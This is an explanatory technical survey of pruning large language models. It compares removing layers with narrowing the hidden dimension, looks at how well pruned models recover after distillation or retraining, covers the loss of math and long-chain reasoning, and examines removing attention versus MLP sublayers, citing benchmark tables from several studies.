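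### A model with far more retraining

NVIDIA made Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B-Depth by removing half the layers of Llama-3.1-8B and then distilling the pruned model on about 94 billion tokens. Shrestha and colleagues finetuned the published model on Dolci responses and measured 23.9% on GSM8K, about half the original's score, and 15.3% on MBPP+, about a third. Even after distillation and finetuning, the pruned model scored only 13% on the first-digit test, barely above the 10% expected from guessing, compared with 58% for the original.

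They treat this as only suggestive evidence because NVIDIA's model differs from their own in how many layers were removed, how NVIDIA chose them, and the data and methods used for retraining. NVIDIA also reports better results after further training on mathematics, code and instructions, but the published model is from before that training.

NVIDIA's own figures make it more likely that the missing layers are responsible. In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024), the version with fewer layers scores 16.8% on GSM8K, while a narrowed version of similar size scores 41.2%. Their MMLU scores are close, at 58.7% and 60.5%. The gap on GSM8K shrinks after instruction tuning.

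### Long chains of reasoning

Errors that build up matter more when a model reasons for thousands of tokens before answering. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed one to three layers from two models trained for long reasoning, Qwen3-8B and s1.1-7B, and tested them on the 30 competition problems in AIME24. Averaged over three ways of choosing the layers, and with 8,192 tokens for reasoning, Qwen3-8B solved 45% of the problems with one layer removed and 15% with two removed. With two layers removed, it gained little from reasoning longer, since it already solved 8% with only 512 tokens. MMLU scores, by contrast, declined gradually as they removed more layers.

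The pruned models often got stuck in loops. Wang and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it repeated a sequence of 30 tokens at least ten times. Removing one layer using BI raised the proportion of looping answers from Qwen3-8B from 10% to 40%, and removing two raised it to 100%. Finetuning on worked solutions cut this to 3% or less, but accuracy on long problems stayed well below that of the intact model. Looping therefore can't fully explain the lost accuracy, which is consistent with the fluent but wrong answers that Shrestha and colleagues found.

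Loops seem to matter more when pruning removes individual weights instead of layers. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) examines problems that a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, could solve before pruning. With 60% of its weights removed, the model never finished its reasoning on 72% of the harder MATH-500 problems and finished with a wrong answer on only 8%.

A small loss of reliability at each step can make a long answer much less likely to be correct. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time before pruning and 97% afterwards, and a single wrong step makes the answer wrong. Over 5 steps, its success rate falls from 95% to 86%, but over 50 steps it falls from 61% to 22%. Length magnifies the damage only if pruning has made individual steps less reliable, and the first-digit test detects that loss.

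The choice of layers still matters a lot. After light finetuning, Qwen3-8B solved 57% of AIME24 problems with layers 33 and 34 removed, but only 20% with layers 17 and 20 removed, the pair selected using BI. These figures are rough because each problem counts for more than three percentage points and Wang and colleagues used the same problems to pick the best training settings.

### Which layers mathematics needs

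Before their work on generative reasoning, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, switched off one layer at a time in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B and tested the models on GSM8K and the harder MATH500. Apart from the first few layers, the most damaging to remove were layer 23 in Qwen and layers 15 and 18 in Llama. Removing one of these typically reduced accuracy by 60 to 80%. Without layer 23, Qwen still set out a reading-speed problem correctly but calculated 120 / 0.4 as 2400 instead of 300.

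TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, had no comparable weak point. The worst single deletion lowered accuracy by 10 to 30%. TriviaQA is a fairer comparison with GSM8K than a multiple-choice test would be, because the models wrote their answers in both. But trivia answers are much shorter, so length may explain part of the difference.

Nepal and colleagues repeated the experiment on versions of both models that developers had trained further by instruction tuning, distillation from a stronger reasoning model, or reinforcement learning. The same layers remained critical in nearly all of these versions, at every level of difficulty. The dependence on these layers therefore seems to arise in pre-training, the original training on large amounts of text. The evidence covers only two model families of similar size.

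Song and colleagues found that the distilled Llama-3.1-8B was slightly more robust to losing deeper layers than the undistilled version, but deleting certain early or middle layers still lowered either version's GSM8K score by as much as 60 points. These results support only a weak version of their interpretation that distillation spreads reasoning more evenly over the layers.

Song and colleagues also compared different kinds of task on the original Llama-3.1-8B. In a retrieval test, where the model had to find the value stored with a given key, deleting one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, and deleting any later layer made almost no difference. HellaSwag, the commonsense test, also depended mainly on early layers. On GSM8K, Qwen3-8B lost more than 50 points in the worst cases, with large drops at layers 6, 23 and 35. Song and colleagues conclude that retrieval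 and knowledge depend on early layers and reasoning on later ones. But they scored the retrieval and commonsense tests by likelihood and GSM8K by generation, so the contrast comes partly from the scoring. The layers that matter most for reasoning also vary by model, since the deletions that hurt Llama most on GSM8K were mostly in its early and middle layers. In models that take both images and text, *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) finds that mathematical reasoning depends mostly on late layers.

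Studies of how models add and subtract suggest why one middle layer can matter so much. In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B problems such as 42 + 20 − 15 to answer in a single token. They replaced each token's residual stream after the first 15 layers with an average over other problems containing the same token, so it held no information about the other numbers. They let the last token attend to the others only in layers 15 and 16. This restricted model still solved 99.5% of the three-number sums that the intact model solved. The numbers therefore reach the last token in those two layers, and the later layers do the calculation. Blocking the transfer in layer 15 alone greatly reduced accuracy on every type of problem.

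Nepal and colleagues also found layer 15 to be one of two critical layers in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. A plausible explanation is that without it, the numbers never reach the place where the model combines them. This can't fully explain the GSM8K results, because the restricted model failed almost completely on short word problems and Python code.

Models may use the same neurons for arithmetic whether a problem is written in symbols, code or words. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) identifies neurons in the late MLP sublayers that are active in all three formats. Keeping only 100 to 500 of these neurons per layer preserved nearly all of a model's ability to add and subtract, while disabling them broke that ability. Deleting a late layer removes the neurons of this kind that it contains, even if most of its other neurons are dispensable.

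A layer that is redundant for multiple choice can therefore be necessary for calculation. In Llama-3.1-8B, deleting a single layer hurt likelihood-scored MMLU mainly when the layer was one of the earliest, but deleting layer 15 or 18 severely damaged the model's mathematics. Keeping those two layers is not enough to protect it. In Wang and colleagues' BI ranking for this model, layers 22 to 29 rank first for removal, which would leave layers 15 and 18 in place. Yet Llama pruned by eight layers with the same kind of score still fell to 0.9% on GSM8K before retraining. Shrestha and colleagues therefore use single deletions to find possible failures, not to predict the effect of removing several layers.

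They also limit their claim to retraining with moderate data and computing power, and do not rule out recovery. They tested arithmetic and bracket matching, which are only two of the skills that written reasoning needs. The tests show that these skills fail, but do not identify the mechanism inside the network.

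## Layers against hidden dimension after retraining

Without retraining, deleting layers harms Llama 2 models somewhat less than cutting their hidden dimension does. After long retraining, the narrowed model usually ends up better than the shortened one. In most of these experiments, however, the narrowed models had fewer MLP neurons or attention heads as well as a smaller hidden dimension.

### Four ways to shrink a 15-billion-parameter model

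Muralidharan and colleagues started from Nemotron-4 15B, an NVIDIA model with 32 layers and a hidden dimension of 6144, and cut it towards 8 billion parameters in four ways. They then trained each smaller model on 1.8 billion tokens by distillation, which pulls its predictions towards those of the original. If p(v) is the probability that the original gives to vocabulary entry v, and q(v) is the pruned model's probability, the quantity that training reduces is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

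D = Σ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and D is zero when the two models make identical predictions. The table also includes a model of similar size that started from random parameters:

| What they cut | Divergence before training | Divergence after | Final loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, neurons and hidden dimension | 6.33 | 0.37 | 2.049 |
| Four layers, plus heads, neurons and hidden dimension | 5.35 | 0.38 | 2.062 |
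| Heads and neurons | 5.07 | 0.42 | 2.101 |
| 16 of the 32 layers | 8.35 | 0.49 | 2.155 |
| (Random parameters) | 12.27 | 2.34 | 3.953 |

The loss in the last column is the logarithm of perplexity. The model with half its layers finished with a perplexity 11% higher than the model in the first row, although it was 21% larger (9.39 billion parameters versus 7.74 billion). Choosing its layers by Block Influence (BI) instead of the perplexity test raised its loss slightly, to 2.177.

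Muralidharan and colleagues write in the caption to these results that width pruning beats depth pruning "but only after retraining". Their own figures contradict this, because the model with half its layers was already the furthest from the original before retraining. Retraining did reverse the order of the other three models. Cutting the hidden dimension as well as heads and neurons was worse at first than cutting only heads and neurons, but better after retraining. The mixture with four fewer layers also started ahead of the model in the first row, but fell behind it within about 200 of the 400 training steps.

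A likely reason for the first reversal is that all these models had to reach a similar size, so keeping the hidden dimension at 6144 meant cutting many more heads and neurons. Shrinking the hidden dimension disturbs the input of every sublayer at once, which does great damage at first, but a few hundred training steps seem to repair most of it.

Another experiment in the same paper isolates the hidden dimension, which none of the four cuts does. Muralidharan and colleagues reduced Nemotron's hidden dimension from 6144 to 4096 and changed nothing else, which left about 10.4 billion parameters. The loss was 5.43 before retraining and 1.92 after retraining on 1.8 billion tokens. The model with half its layers reached 2.155 with 9.39 billion parameters. If both losses were measured on the same held-out text, as seems likely, the gap is probably too large for the difference in size to explain.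 This is the most direct evidence that a model recovers better from a smaller hidden dimension than from fewer layers.

The shortened model did not get the best available training, though. Muralidharan and colleagues recommend that a model with far fewer layers also learn to match the original's intermediate vectors, but the model with a loss of 2.155 learned to match only the output probabilities. Such training details can matter more than the choice between pruning depth and pruning width. Swapping the two distributions in the divergence raised the same model's final loss to 2.665, an increase about five times as large as the gap between depth and width.

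"Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation" recommends pruning width rather than depth in models of up to 15 billion parameters, and the 8- and 4-billion-parameter models released with the paper both keep all 32 layers. Those two models are weak evidence for the recommendation, because the search that produced their shapes considered only 29 to 32 layers and so could not have found a good shape with 20.

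### Two versions of Llama 3.1 with 4.5 billion parameters

*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* compares the version of Llama-3.1-8B that lost 16 of its 32 layers with a narrowed version of equal size. The narrowed version kept every layer and attention head, but its hidden dimension was cut from 4096 to 3072 and its MLP inner dimension from 14,336 to 9,216. NVIDIA then trained each pruned model by distillation on 94 billion tokens, using the intact model's predictions as targets. Because NVIDIA did not have Llama's original training data, it had first finetuned the intact model on about 100 billion tokens of its own data to improve those predictions.

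When the NVIDIA team removed the 16 layers that individually looked least important, accuracy on WinoGrande, the pronoun test, was 50%, which is chance. Removing a continuous block instead, layers 16 to 31 counting from 1, left accuracy at 59.5%. Removing the block also gave better results during distillation, so the team did this for the final model.

The base models are the results of distillation alone. NVIDIA then tuned both on mathematics and code, on general instructions, and on preferences between answers:

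| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | 16 layers removed | Narrowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Base models** | | | |
| MMLU | 65.3 | 58.7 | 60.5 |
| WinoGrande | 77.3 | 72.1 | 73.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 57.9 | 52.6 | 55.6 |
| HellaSwag | 81.8 | 73.2 | 76.1 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 45.0 | 38.2 | 42.9 |
| XLSum (summaries) | 30.0 | 27.2 | 28.7 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 42.3 | 30.7 | 32.4 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | 48.6 | 16.8 | 41.2 |
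| **Instruction-tuned models** | | | |
| MMLU | 69.4 | 61.2 | 59.9 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 30.4 | 32.6 | 30.4 |
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 44.3 | 55.9 | 55.0 |
| GSM8K | 83.8 | 71.1 | 79.8 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 72.6 | 42.7 | 47.0 |
| MBPP | 72.8 | 60.3 | 65.1 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 80.4 | 66.8 | 79.5 |

The narrowed base model beats the shortened one on all eight tests, by 1.4 to 4.7 points on seven of them and by 24.4 points on GSM8K. Instruction tuning reduces the GSM8K gap to 8.7 points and gives the shortened model a small lead on MMLU, GPQA and BFCL. The narrowed model stays well ahead on mathematics, code and following instructions.

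The narrowed model also began distillation with a lower loss than the shortened one, and its loss stayed lower throughout. So in both NVIDIA comparisons, removing half the layers was the worse choice both before and after retraining. This is compatible with the one-shot results that favour depth pruning, which mostly come from removing about a quarter of the layers of Llama 2 models. Removing half is a much larger cut, and Llama-3.1-8B tolerates layer removal poorly.

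### Where removing layers keeps up

With much lighter retraining, depth and width can come out level. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Shortened LLaMA*, removed layers from LLaMA-7B and from Vicuna-13B, a chat model built on LLaMA. They compared the results with LLM-Pruner, which removed heads and MLP neurons. Both kinds of model had the same retraining on 50,000 instruction examples with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices. Accuracy is the average over seven question sets, and perplexity is on WikiText-2:

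| Model and size after pruning | Accuracy, layers removed (%) | Accuracy, heads and neurons removed (%) | Perplexity, layers removed | Perplexity, heads and neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, 5.5B | 61.9 | 61.8 | 17.7 | 17.6 |
| LLaMA-7B, 4.5B | 55.2 | 55.5 | 23.1 | 24.2 |
| Vicuna-13B, 10.5B | 64.9 | 65.3 | 16.1 | 16.0 |
| Vicuna-13B, 8.3B | 59.1 | 59.7 | 22.1 | 22.2 |

These results are ties. The layers pruned in the table are those whose removal raised perplexity least. Choosing layers by a gradient-based score instead gave LLaMA-7B, pruned to 5.5 billion parameters, higher accuracy (63.5%) but worse perplexity (20.2).

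With heavier pruning and the same light retraining, removing width works better than removing layers. When Kim and colleagues cut Vicuna-7B to 3.7 billion parameters, accuracy was 47.0% with fewer layers and 50.1% with fewer heads and neurons. At 2.7 billion parameters, the figures were 40.1% and 44.3%, respectively, compared with about 36% for random guessing.

All the parameters of the shortened models were then trained on a large text collection, which took up to two weeks on eight GPUs. The 2.7-billion-parameter model's score rose to 55.0%, well above every narrowed model of that size. None of the narrowed models had this training, so the result shows the value of long retraining but is little evidence about whether it is better to cut depth or width. All the width methods in the paper also leave the hidden dimension at full size.

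The retraining curves in *Compression Trinity* show no significant difference between halving the layers of Llama-2-7B and halving its MLP inner dimension, and in some cases the model with fewer layers appears slightly better. Halving the layers leaves about 3.5 billion parameters, while halving the MLP inner dimension leaves about 4.6 billion because it doesn't shrink the attention weights. Similar results from the smaller model therefore count in favor of removing layers.

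That result is hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's, where removing heads and neurons still worked better than removing layers. The curves are preliminary, so they are weaker evidence than NVIDIA's benchmark scores. They also don't cover pruning the hidden dimension, and Nemotron recovered better when the cut included that dimension than when the whole cut came from heads and neurons.

### The same shapes with and without inherited parameters

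The narrowed model might win because pruning width preserves more of the original's abilities, or simply because 32 narrow layers make a better network than 16 wide ones. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, ran the experiments needed to separate these explanations. They took the two 4.5-billion-parameter shapes that NVIDIA had used for Llama 3.1 and trained each on up to 500 billion tokens of web text, starting either from pruned parameters or from random ones. They used ordinary next-token training and no distillation. The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2, and the pruned models come from Meta's released Llama-3.1-8B:

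| Training tokens | Random start, 16 wide layers | Random start, 32 narrow layers | Pruned, 16 wide layers | Pruned, 32 narrow layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 12.75 | 12.55 | 9.04 | 7.80 |
| 50 billion | 10.77 | 11.17 | 8.61 | 7.47 |
| 250 billion | 9.01 | 8.69 | 8.03 | 7.16 |
| 500 billion | 8.46 | 8.15 | 7.83 | 7.01 |

Among the pruned models, the narrowed one is ahead at every stage, although its lead shrinks with training. Among the models trained from random parameters, the two shapes are close. The 16-layer shape is ahead at 50 billion tokens, and the 32-layer shape is ahead at 250 and 500 billion. Each setting had only one run, so the 16-layer shape's early lead may be chance.

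These figures suggest that both explanations are partly right. After 500 billion tokens, the difference in log perplexity between the shapes is 0.11 for the pruned models and 0.04 for those trained from scratch. About a third of the narrowed model's advantage therefore appears to come from its shape, and the rest from the parameters it inherited. At 50 billion tokens, the narrow shape was the worse of the two when trained from scratch, yet the narrowed Llama was clearly better than the shortened one.

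Starting from inherited parameters instead of random ones reduced the training tokens needed by a factor of roughly eight for the shortened Llama and more than 25 for the narrowed one. The shortened Llama reached 9.04 with 30 billion tokens, about the same as the 9.01 that a randomly initialized model of the same shape reached with 250 billion. The narrowed Llama reached 8.46 with only 10 billion tokens, which is better than the result for a randomly initialized model of its shape after 250 billion. These figures exclude the 15 trillion tokens Meta used to train the original.

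To include the original model's training in the comparison, Xu and colleagues trained their own copy of the 8-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens, pruned it and retrained it on 50 billion. They compared the result with a model of the same smaller shape trained from scratch on all 250 billion tokens. The 16-layer model did better when trained from scratch, with a perplexity of 9.01 against 9.41 and an average accuracy of 66.2% against 64.4%. Training only the small model also takes less compute, so pruning layers makes sense mainly when someone else has already trained the large one.

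They reach the same conclusion for the narrowed model, which had a perplexity of 8.69 when trained from scratch and 9.01 when pruned and retrained on 50 billion tokens. The 9.01 is doubtful, because their appendix gives 8.03 for the same pruned model after only 30 billion tokens, and an even narrower model with 3.1 billion parameters reached 8.62 after 50 billion. Extra training data should not make a model so much worse, so something probably went wrong in the 50-billion-token run or its evaluation. With the 30-billion-token result, the pruned model would have lower perplexity than the one trained from scratch.

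Xu and colleagues also write that the advantage of pruning vanishes when they remove about 81% of the parameters. This holds only for depth. The next table gives WikiText-2 perplexity after 50 billion tokens, with the pruned models starting from the researchers' own copy of the large model:

| Approximate size | Layers kept, at full width | Random start | Pruned start | Hidden dimension, with 32 layers | Random start | Pruned start |
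|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5B | 16 | 10.77 | 9.41 | 3072 | 11.17 | 9.01 |
| 3B | 8 | 13.70 | 12.89 | 2432 | 12.23 | 8.62 |
| 2B | 4 | 17.69 | 17.48 | 1792 | 13.26 | 9.76 |
| 1.5B | 2 | 25.16 | 25.48 | 1536 | 14.08 | 9.71 |

When only four layers remain, a model that inherits its parameters does hardly better than one that starts from random parameters, and with two layers it does slightly worse. Models that keep all 32 layers still benefit greatly from inherited parameters when the hidden dimension is cut to 1536, little more than a third of its original size. The scores of these narrower models do not fall steadily with size, so the exact values are uncertain, but the contrast with the shortened models is far too large to be noise.

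During training, each layer adapts to the outputs of the layers below it and to the inputs that the layers above it use. Removing 30 of 32 layers destroys nearly all of these relationships. Reducing the hidden dimension keeps the operations in order and removes part of each one, which may be why the remaining parameters stay useful for longer.

### Choosing the shape before training

Researchers had asked how to divide parameters between depth and width before pruning made the question practical. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) trained small models with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters, making some deeper and narrower than others at each size. Deeper models predicted text better and were better at combining familiar parts in new ways, but the benefit of each extra layer shrank quickly. The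 paper recommended somewhat shallower models than usual, because time per token grows roughly in proportion to the number of layers.

The random-start results from Xu and colleagues fit this pattern at a larger scale. At a fixed size, going from 32 layers to 16 changes little, while going down to eight, four or two layers hurts performance more and more. But the extreme cases make depth look more important than it is. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 entries, so at full width its embedding and output head hold 1.05 billion parameters. This leaves only about 0.44 billion for the layers of the two-layer model, compared with about 1.2 billion in the layers of the narrow model of similar total size.

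The comparison is much fairer at 4.5 billion parameters, where the 16 wide layers have about 3.5 billion parameters and the 32 narrow ones have 3.7 billion. After 500 billion tokens, the narrow model is better, with a perplexity of 8.15 against 8.46. A 16-layer network can therefore learn to predict text almost as well as a 32-layer one if it is trained with 16 layers from the start. This does not show that 16 layers can be deleted from a trained network.

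Xu and colleagues tested their models on perplexity and short questions but not on mathematics, so we cannot tell from their results whether a 16-layer network trained from scratch would also do badly at the GSM8K word problems. It therefore remains unclear whether the shortened Llama did badly because 16 layers give it too few sequential steps.

### Speed

The strongest practical argument for removing layers is speed. In NVIDIA's tests, the shortened version of Llama-3.1-8B processed 2.7 times as many requests per second as the original, and the narrowed version processed about 1.8 times as many. Both speedups include the effect of larger batches, since the pruned models handled 64 requests at once and the original handled 32.

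The difference arises because layers run one after another, while a GPU does most of the arithmetic within a layer in parallel. Halving the number of layers halves the number of sequential steps. Making each layer smaller saves less time, particularly when the GPU was not fully used to begin with.

The difference is larger when a model serves one user at a time. In tests by Kim and colleagues on an H100 GPU, the original LLaMA-7B took 2.4 seconds to write 128 tokens. Versions with 5.5 billion parameters took 1.9 seconds with fewer layers, but 3.0 to 3.2 seconds with fewer heads and neurons. Kim and colleagues attribute the slowdown from narrowing to matrix sizes that GPUs handle inefficiently, many of them not divisible by eight. In principle, narrowing should not slow a model that writes one token at a time, because most of the time goes to moving parameters from memory and a narrowed model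 has fewer to move. NVIDIA chose round sizes and used software optimised for its own GPUs, and its narrowed model ran faster than the original.

Comparing models of equal size therefore ignores the speed advantage of depth pruning, but one can also narrow a model further until it is just as fast. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, the 16-layer model with 4.5 billion parameters trained 1.9 times as fast as the original on Google's TPU chips. A 32-layer model with a hidden dimension of 2432 and 3.1 billion parameters trained 2.0 times as fast. After pruning and 50 billion tokens of retraining, the 16-layer model had an average accuracy of 64.4% and a perplexity of 9.41, while the narrowed model had 64.9% and 8.62. The narrowed model was thus slightly better at nearly the same training speed, with fewer parameters. The result might differ for single-user generation, where removing layers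 increases speed the most.

### Why recovery is a poor test of redundancy

A pruned model's score after retraining depends on what the model kept from the original, its new shape, and what it learned during retraining. The score can therefore contradict the result of a one-shot test.

Xu and colleagues pruned their own version of the 8-billion-parameter model. Before retraining, its perplexity on WikiText-2 was 364 with half the layers removed and 36,762 with the layers narrowed. By this one-shot test, the removed dimensions were far less redundant than the removed layers. After retraining, the narrowed model performed better at every budget for which they report both, including 500 billion tokens, where its perplexity was 7.14 against 7.96. With Meta's version of the same model, the narrowed network was already ahead before retraining, at 182 against 600. The cut that does less immediate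 harm can therefore differ even between two models with identical architecture.

Xu and colleagues suggest that removing channels left the residual stream badly scaled for the sublayers that read it. Bad scaling can be easy to repair, but until then it can ruin every prediction and raise one-shot perplexity enormously, even if the network has kept most of what it learned.

Good recovery after retraining does not prove that the removed part was redundant either, because a smaller network can learn the task again. A 16-layer model trained from random parameters on 250 billion tokens did better than one of the same shape that was pruned from a larger model trained on 200 billion tokens and then retrained on 50 billion. The first model inherited nothing from the larger one, so its performance does not show that all the larger model's layers were redundant.

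Long retraining also adds knowledge that the original model lacked. The 8-billion-parameter copy had a perplexity of 9.0 after its 200 billion tokens. After a further 250 billion, the version with half its layers reached 8.16 and the narrowed version 7.60. Because both ended with lower perplexity than the model they were pruned from, their final scores cannot measure how much of that model survived pruning.

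How well a pruned model recovers depends on the method of retraining as well as the amount. Muralidharan and colleagues compared several ways of making a 4-billion-parameter model from Nemotron-4 15B with the same amount of compute, so the original model's redundancy was the same in each case. After ordinary next-token training, the pruned model scored 24.6% on MMLU, which is no better than guessing. After distillation, it scored 37.8%. The score rose to 42.5% when they pruned the original to 8 billion parameters and retrained it before cutting it to 4 billion.

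When billions of tokens of retraining are available, these results favour narrowing the model, including its hidden dimension, over removing many layers. They do not contradict the finding by Men and colleagues that, without retraining, Llama 2 models lose less on exam questions from deleting layers than from narrowing. A retrained model can also recover most of its score on one benchmark without regaining every ability. After 94 billion tokens of distillation, the shortened Llama had 90% of the original's MMLU score but only about a third of its GSM8K score.

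## Attention sublayers and MLP sublayers

Deleting a layer removes both its attention sublayer and its MLP sublayer, so it cannot show which of the two the model needed. *What Matters in Transformers?* (He, Sun et al., 2024) removed them separately. In Llama-2-13B, removing eight of the 40 attention sublayers barely changed average accuracy, while removing eight MLP sublayers lowered it almost as much as removing eight full layers.

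### Scoring and dropping a sublayer

The score is Block Influence (BI) applied to half a layer. If x is the residual stream that enters a sublayer and f is the sublayer's function, then

S = 1 − cos( x, x + f(Norm(x)) )

He and colleagues average this over 256 passages of web text, rank all the sublayers of one kind, and remove the lowest-scoring ones in a single step, without retraining. Rescoring after each removal gave worse results. With eight attention sublayers removed from Mistral-7B, average accuracy on four tests was 62.1% with rescoring and 66.9% without it.

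The second vector in the formula has to include x. When He and colleagues instead compared x with the sublayer's output alone, removing the four lowest-ranked MLP sublayers from Mistral-7B cut accuracy on the same four tests to 31.2%, which is what guessing would score. Removing the four chosen with the correct formula left accuracy at 64.5%.

A low score usually means that the sublayer adds little. Saikumar and Varghese (2025), in *GatePrune*, show that when a sublayer makes a small addition v to the stream x, its score is at most about ‖v‖² / (2‖x‖²). An addition one tenth as long as the stream scores at most about 0.005. By this measure, the least important sublayers of both kinds are mostly in the deeper layers, and attention sublayers score lower than MLP sublayers.

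The table shows the results for Llama-2-13B. The averages cover eight multiple-choice and yes-or-no tests, and the parameter counts follow from the model's dimensions (105 million per attention sublayer and 212 million per MLP):

| Removed from Llama-2-13B | Parameters removed | Average accuracy (%) | MMLU (%) | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 68.2 | 55.1 | 1.00× |
| 8 attention sublayers | 0.84B | 68.1 | 54.5 | 1.13× |
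| 4 MLP sublayers | 0.85B | 66.9 | 54.8 | 1.04× |
| 4 full layers | 1.27B | 65.8 | 54.8 | 1.11× |
| 16 attention sublayers | 1.68B | 66.1 | 48.2 | 1.29× |
| 8 MLP sublayers | 1.70B | 61.9 | 54.5 | 1.08× |
| 20 attention sublayers | 2.10B | 64.9 | 51.5 | 1.40× |
| 8 full layers | 2.54B | 60.7 | 53.8 | 1.24× |

Per sublayer, attention is clearly easier to remove than the MLP. Larger models tolerate the loss of even more attention sublayers. Llama-2-70B averaged 73.9% intact, 73.8% with 32 of its 80 attention sublayers removed, and 71.5% with 40 removed. Llama-3-70B averaged 75.1% intact on four tests, then 75.2% and 73.3% with the same numbers removed.

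Llama-3-8B, the smaller Llama 3 model, averaged 67.6% on those four tests when intact, 67.4% with eight of its 32 attention sublayers removed, and 65.8% with twelve removed. With sixteen removed, the average fell sharply to 55.4%, and MMLU dropped from 65.5% to 38.2%.

Other researchers have found the same difference. Siddiqui, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *A deeper look at depth pruning of LLMs*, removed a third of Mistral-7B's attention sublayers without lowering its MMLU score. *FinerCut* (2024) describes a different selection method that could remove either kind of sublayer. When it removed a quarter of all sublayers, most were attention, including every attention sublayer from 18 to 28 in Llama-3-8B. It removed a more even mix of the two kinds from Mixtral-8x7B, which replaces each MLP with a set of smaller ones and uses only a few of them for each token.

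The newer Qwen models lose more accuracy when attention sublayers are removed. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, applied the method to five models. With twelve attention sublayers removed, accuracy on the science questions of ARC-Easy fell by 3 to 5 points in Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, but by 17 and 20 points in two Qwen3 models.

How much accuracy a model loses when MLP sublayers are removed depends on which ones are removed. Tropeano et al. point out that removing four from Mistral-7B cut MMLU accuracy from over 60% to under 30% in experiments by Siddiqui et al. He et al. also removed four from Mistral-7B but still measured 61.7%. The two experiments probably removed different sublayers, since a poor rule for ranking sublayers by importance can easily select essential ones for removal.

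### The same comparison at equal parameters

An MLP sublayer in Llama-2-13B has twice as many parameters as an attention sublayer, so removing eight MLP sublayers is fairly compared with removing sixteen attention sublayers. Removing the attention sublayers leaves a higher average score (66.1% versus 61.9%) but a lower MMLU score (48.2% versus 54.5%).

Both results are less reliable than they look. Attention's lead falls from 4.2 points to 2.5 if we leave out BoolQ, a yes-or-no reading test on which the model with eight MLPs removed scored 63.4%, about the same as always answering "yes". On MMLU, the score was oddly higher with 20 attention sublayers removed (51.5%) than with 16. But even 51.5% is below the score with eight MLPs removed, so attention's disadvantage on MMLU is probably real.

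The lead shrinks further in models with grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one set of keys and values. This makes two of the four attention matrices much smaller. In each layer of Llama-3-8B, attention has 42 million parameters, about a fifth of the total, and the MLP has 176 million. Removing 16 attention sublayers is enough to break the model but cuts only 8% of its parameters.

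Llama-2-70B has the same design. He and colleagues tested it with enough different cuts to match sizes approximately:

| Removed from Llama-2-70B | Parameters removed | Average accuracy (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 73.9 | 68.5 |
| 16 attention sublayers | 2.4B | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| 4 MLP sublayers | 2.8B | 73.2 | 68.7 |
| 32 attention sublayers | 4.8B | 73.8 | 68.4 |
| 8 MLP sublayers | 5.6B | 72.5 | 68.7 |
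| 40 attention sublayers | 6.0B | 71.5 | 66.2 |
| 8 full layers | 6.8B | 67.7 | 55.1 |
| 16 MLP sublayers | 11.3B | 65.9 | 69.1 |

Removing attention sublayers works slightly better than removing MLP sublayers for small cuts, but the advantage is gone once about 6 billion parameters have been removed. Beyond that, there is soon no attention left to remove, because all 80 attention sublayers hold only about 12 billion of the model's 69 billion parameters.

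*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) compared removing full layers from Gemma-3-4B with removing only attention sublayers, at equal parameter savings. Removing four full layers reduced average accuracy on eight tests from 64.8% to 58.9%. Saving as many parameters from attention alone required removing 23 of the 34 attention sublayers, which reduced accuracy to 33.1%, about chance, and raised perplexity to 2.5 million.

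Removing some attention sublayers and some MLP sublayers seems to work best. He and colleagues ranked both kinds in a single list, which led them to remove about 18 attention sublayers from Llama-2-13B before any MLPs. With 31 sublayers removed, the model kept 90% of its MMLU score. They also pruned Vicuna-13B this way to the same size as a model from *Shortened LLaMA*, the earlier work on removing full layers. Their version averaged 60.7% on four tests without retraining, while the retrained models with full layers removed averaged 60.3% and 60.6%.

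### Computation and memory

Removing attention sublayers saves much more time and working memory than their parameter count would lead one to expect. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This store is called the KV cache, and only attention sublayers use it, each adding its own keys and values. For 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the cache of Llama-2-13B takes up 52 gigabytes, twice as much as the model's weights at 16 bits each. Removing half the attention sublayers reduces the cache to 26 gigabytes.

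Attention also compares each token with all the earlier ones, so its computation per token grows with the length of the text. According to Saikumar and Varghese, attention takes twice as long as the MLP at about 3,000 tokens and three times as long at 7,000. This is why removing sixteen attention sublayers made Llama-2-13B 29% faster, while removing eight MLPs of the same total size made it only 8% faster. These speeds, from He et al., were measured with 2,048 tokens of input, 2,048 of output and many sequences at once, which favours removing attention. With a short prompt and one user, the model spends most of its time reading weights from memory, so the difference should be smaller.

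### Why attention adds so little

In the revised version of their study, *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* (2026), He and colleagues attribute the redundancy of attention to three properties that limit how much it can change the stream:

- Attention patterns are sparse, so a head takes most of its output from very few tokens.
- The vectors of different tokens have become too similar, which researchers call over-smoothing. An average of similar vectors tells each token little that it does not already have.
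- Attention outputs are small compared with the stream.

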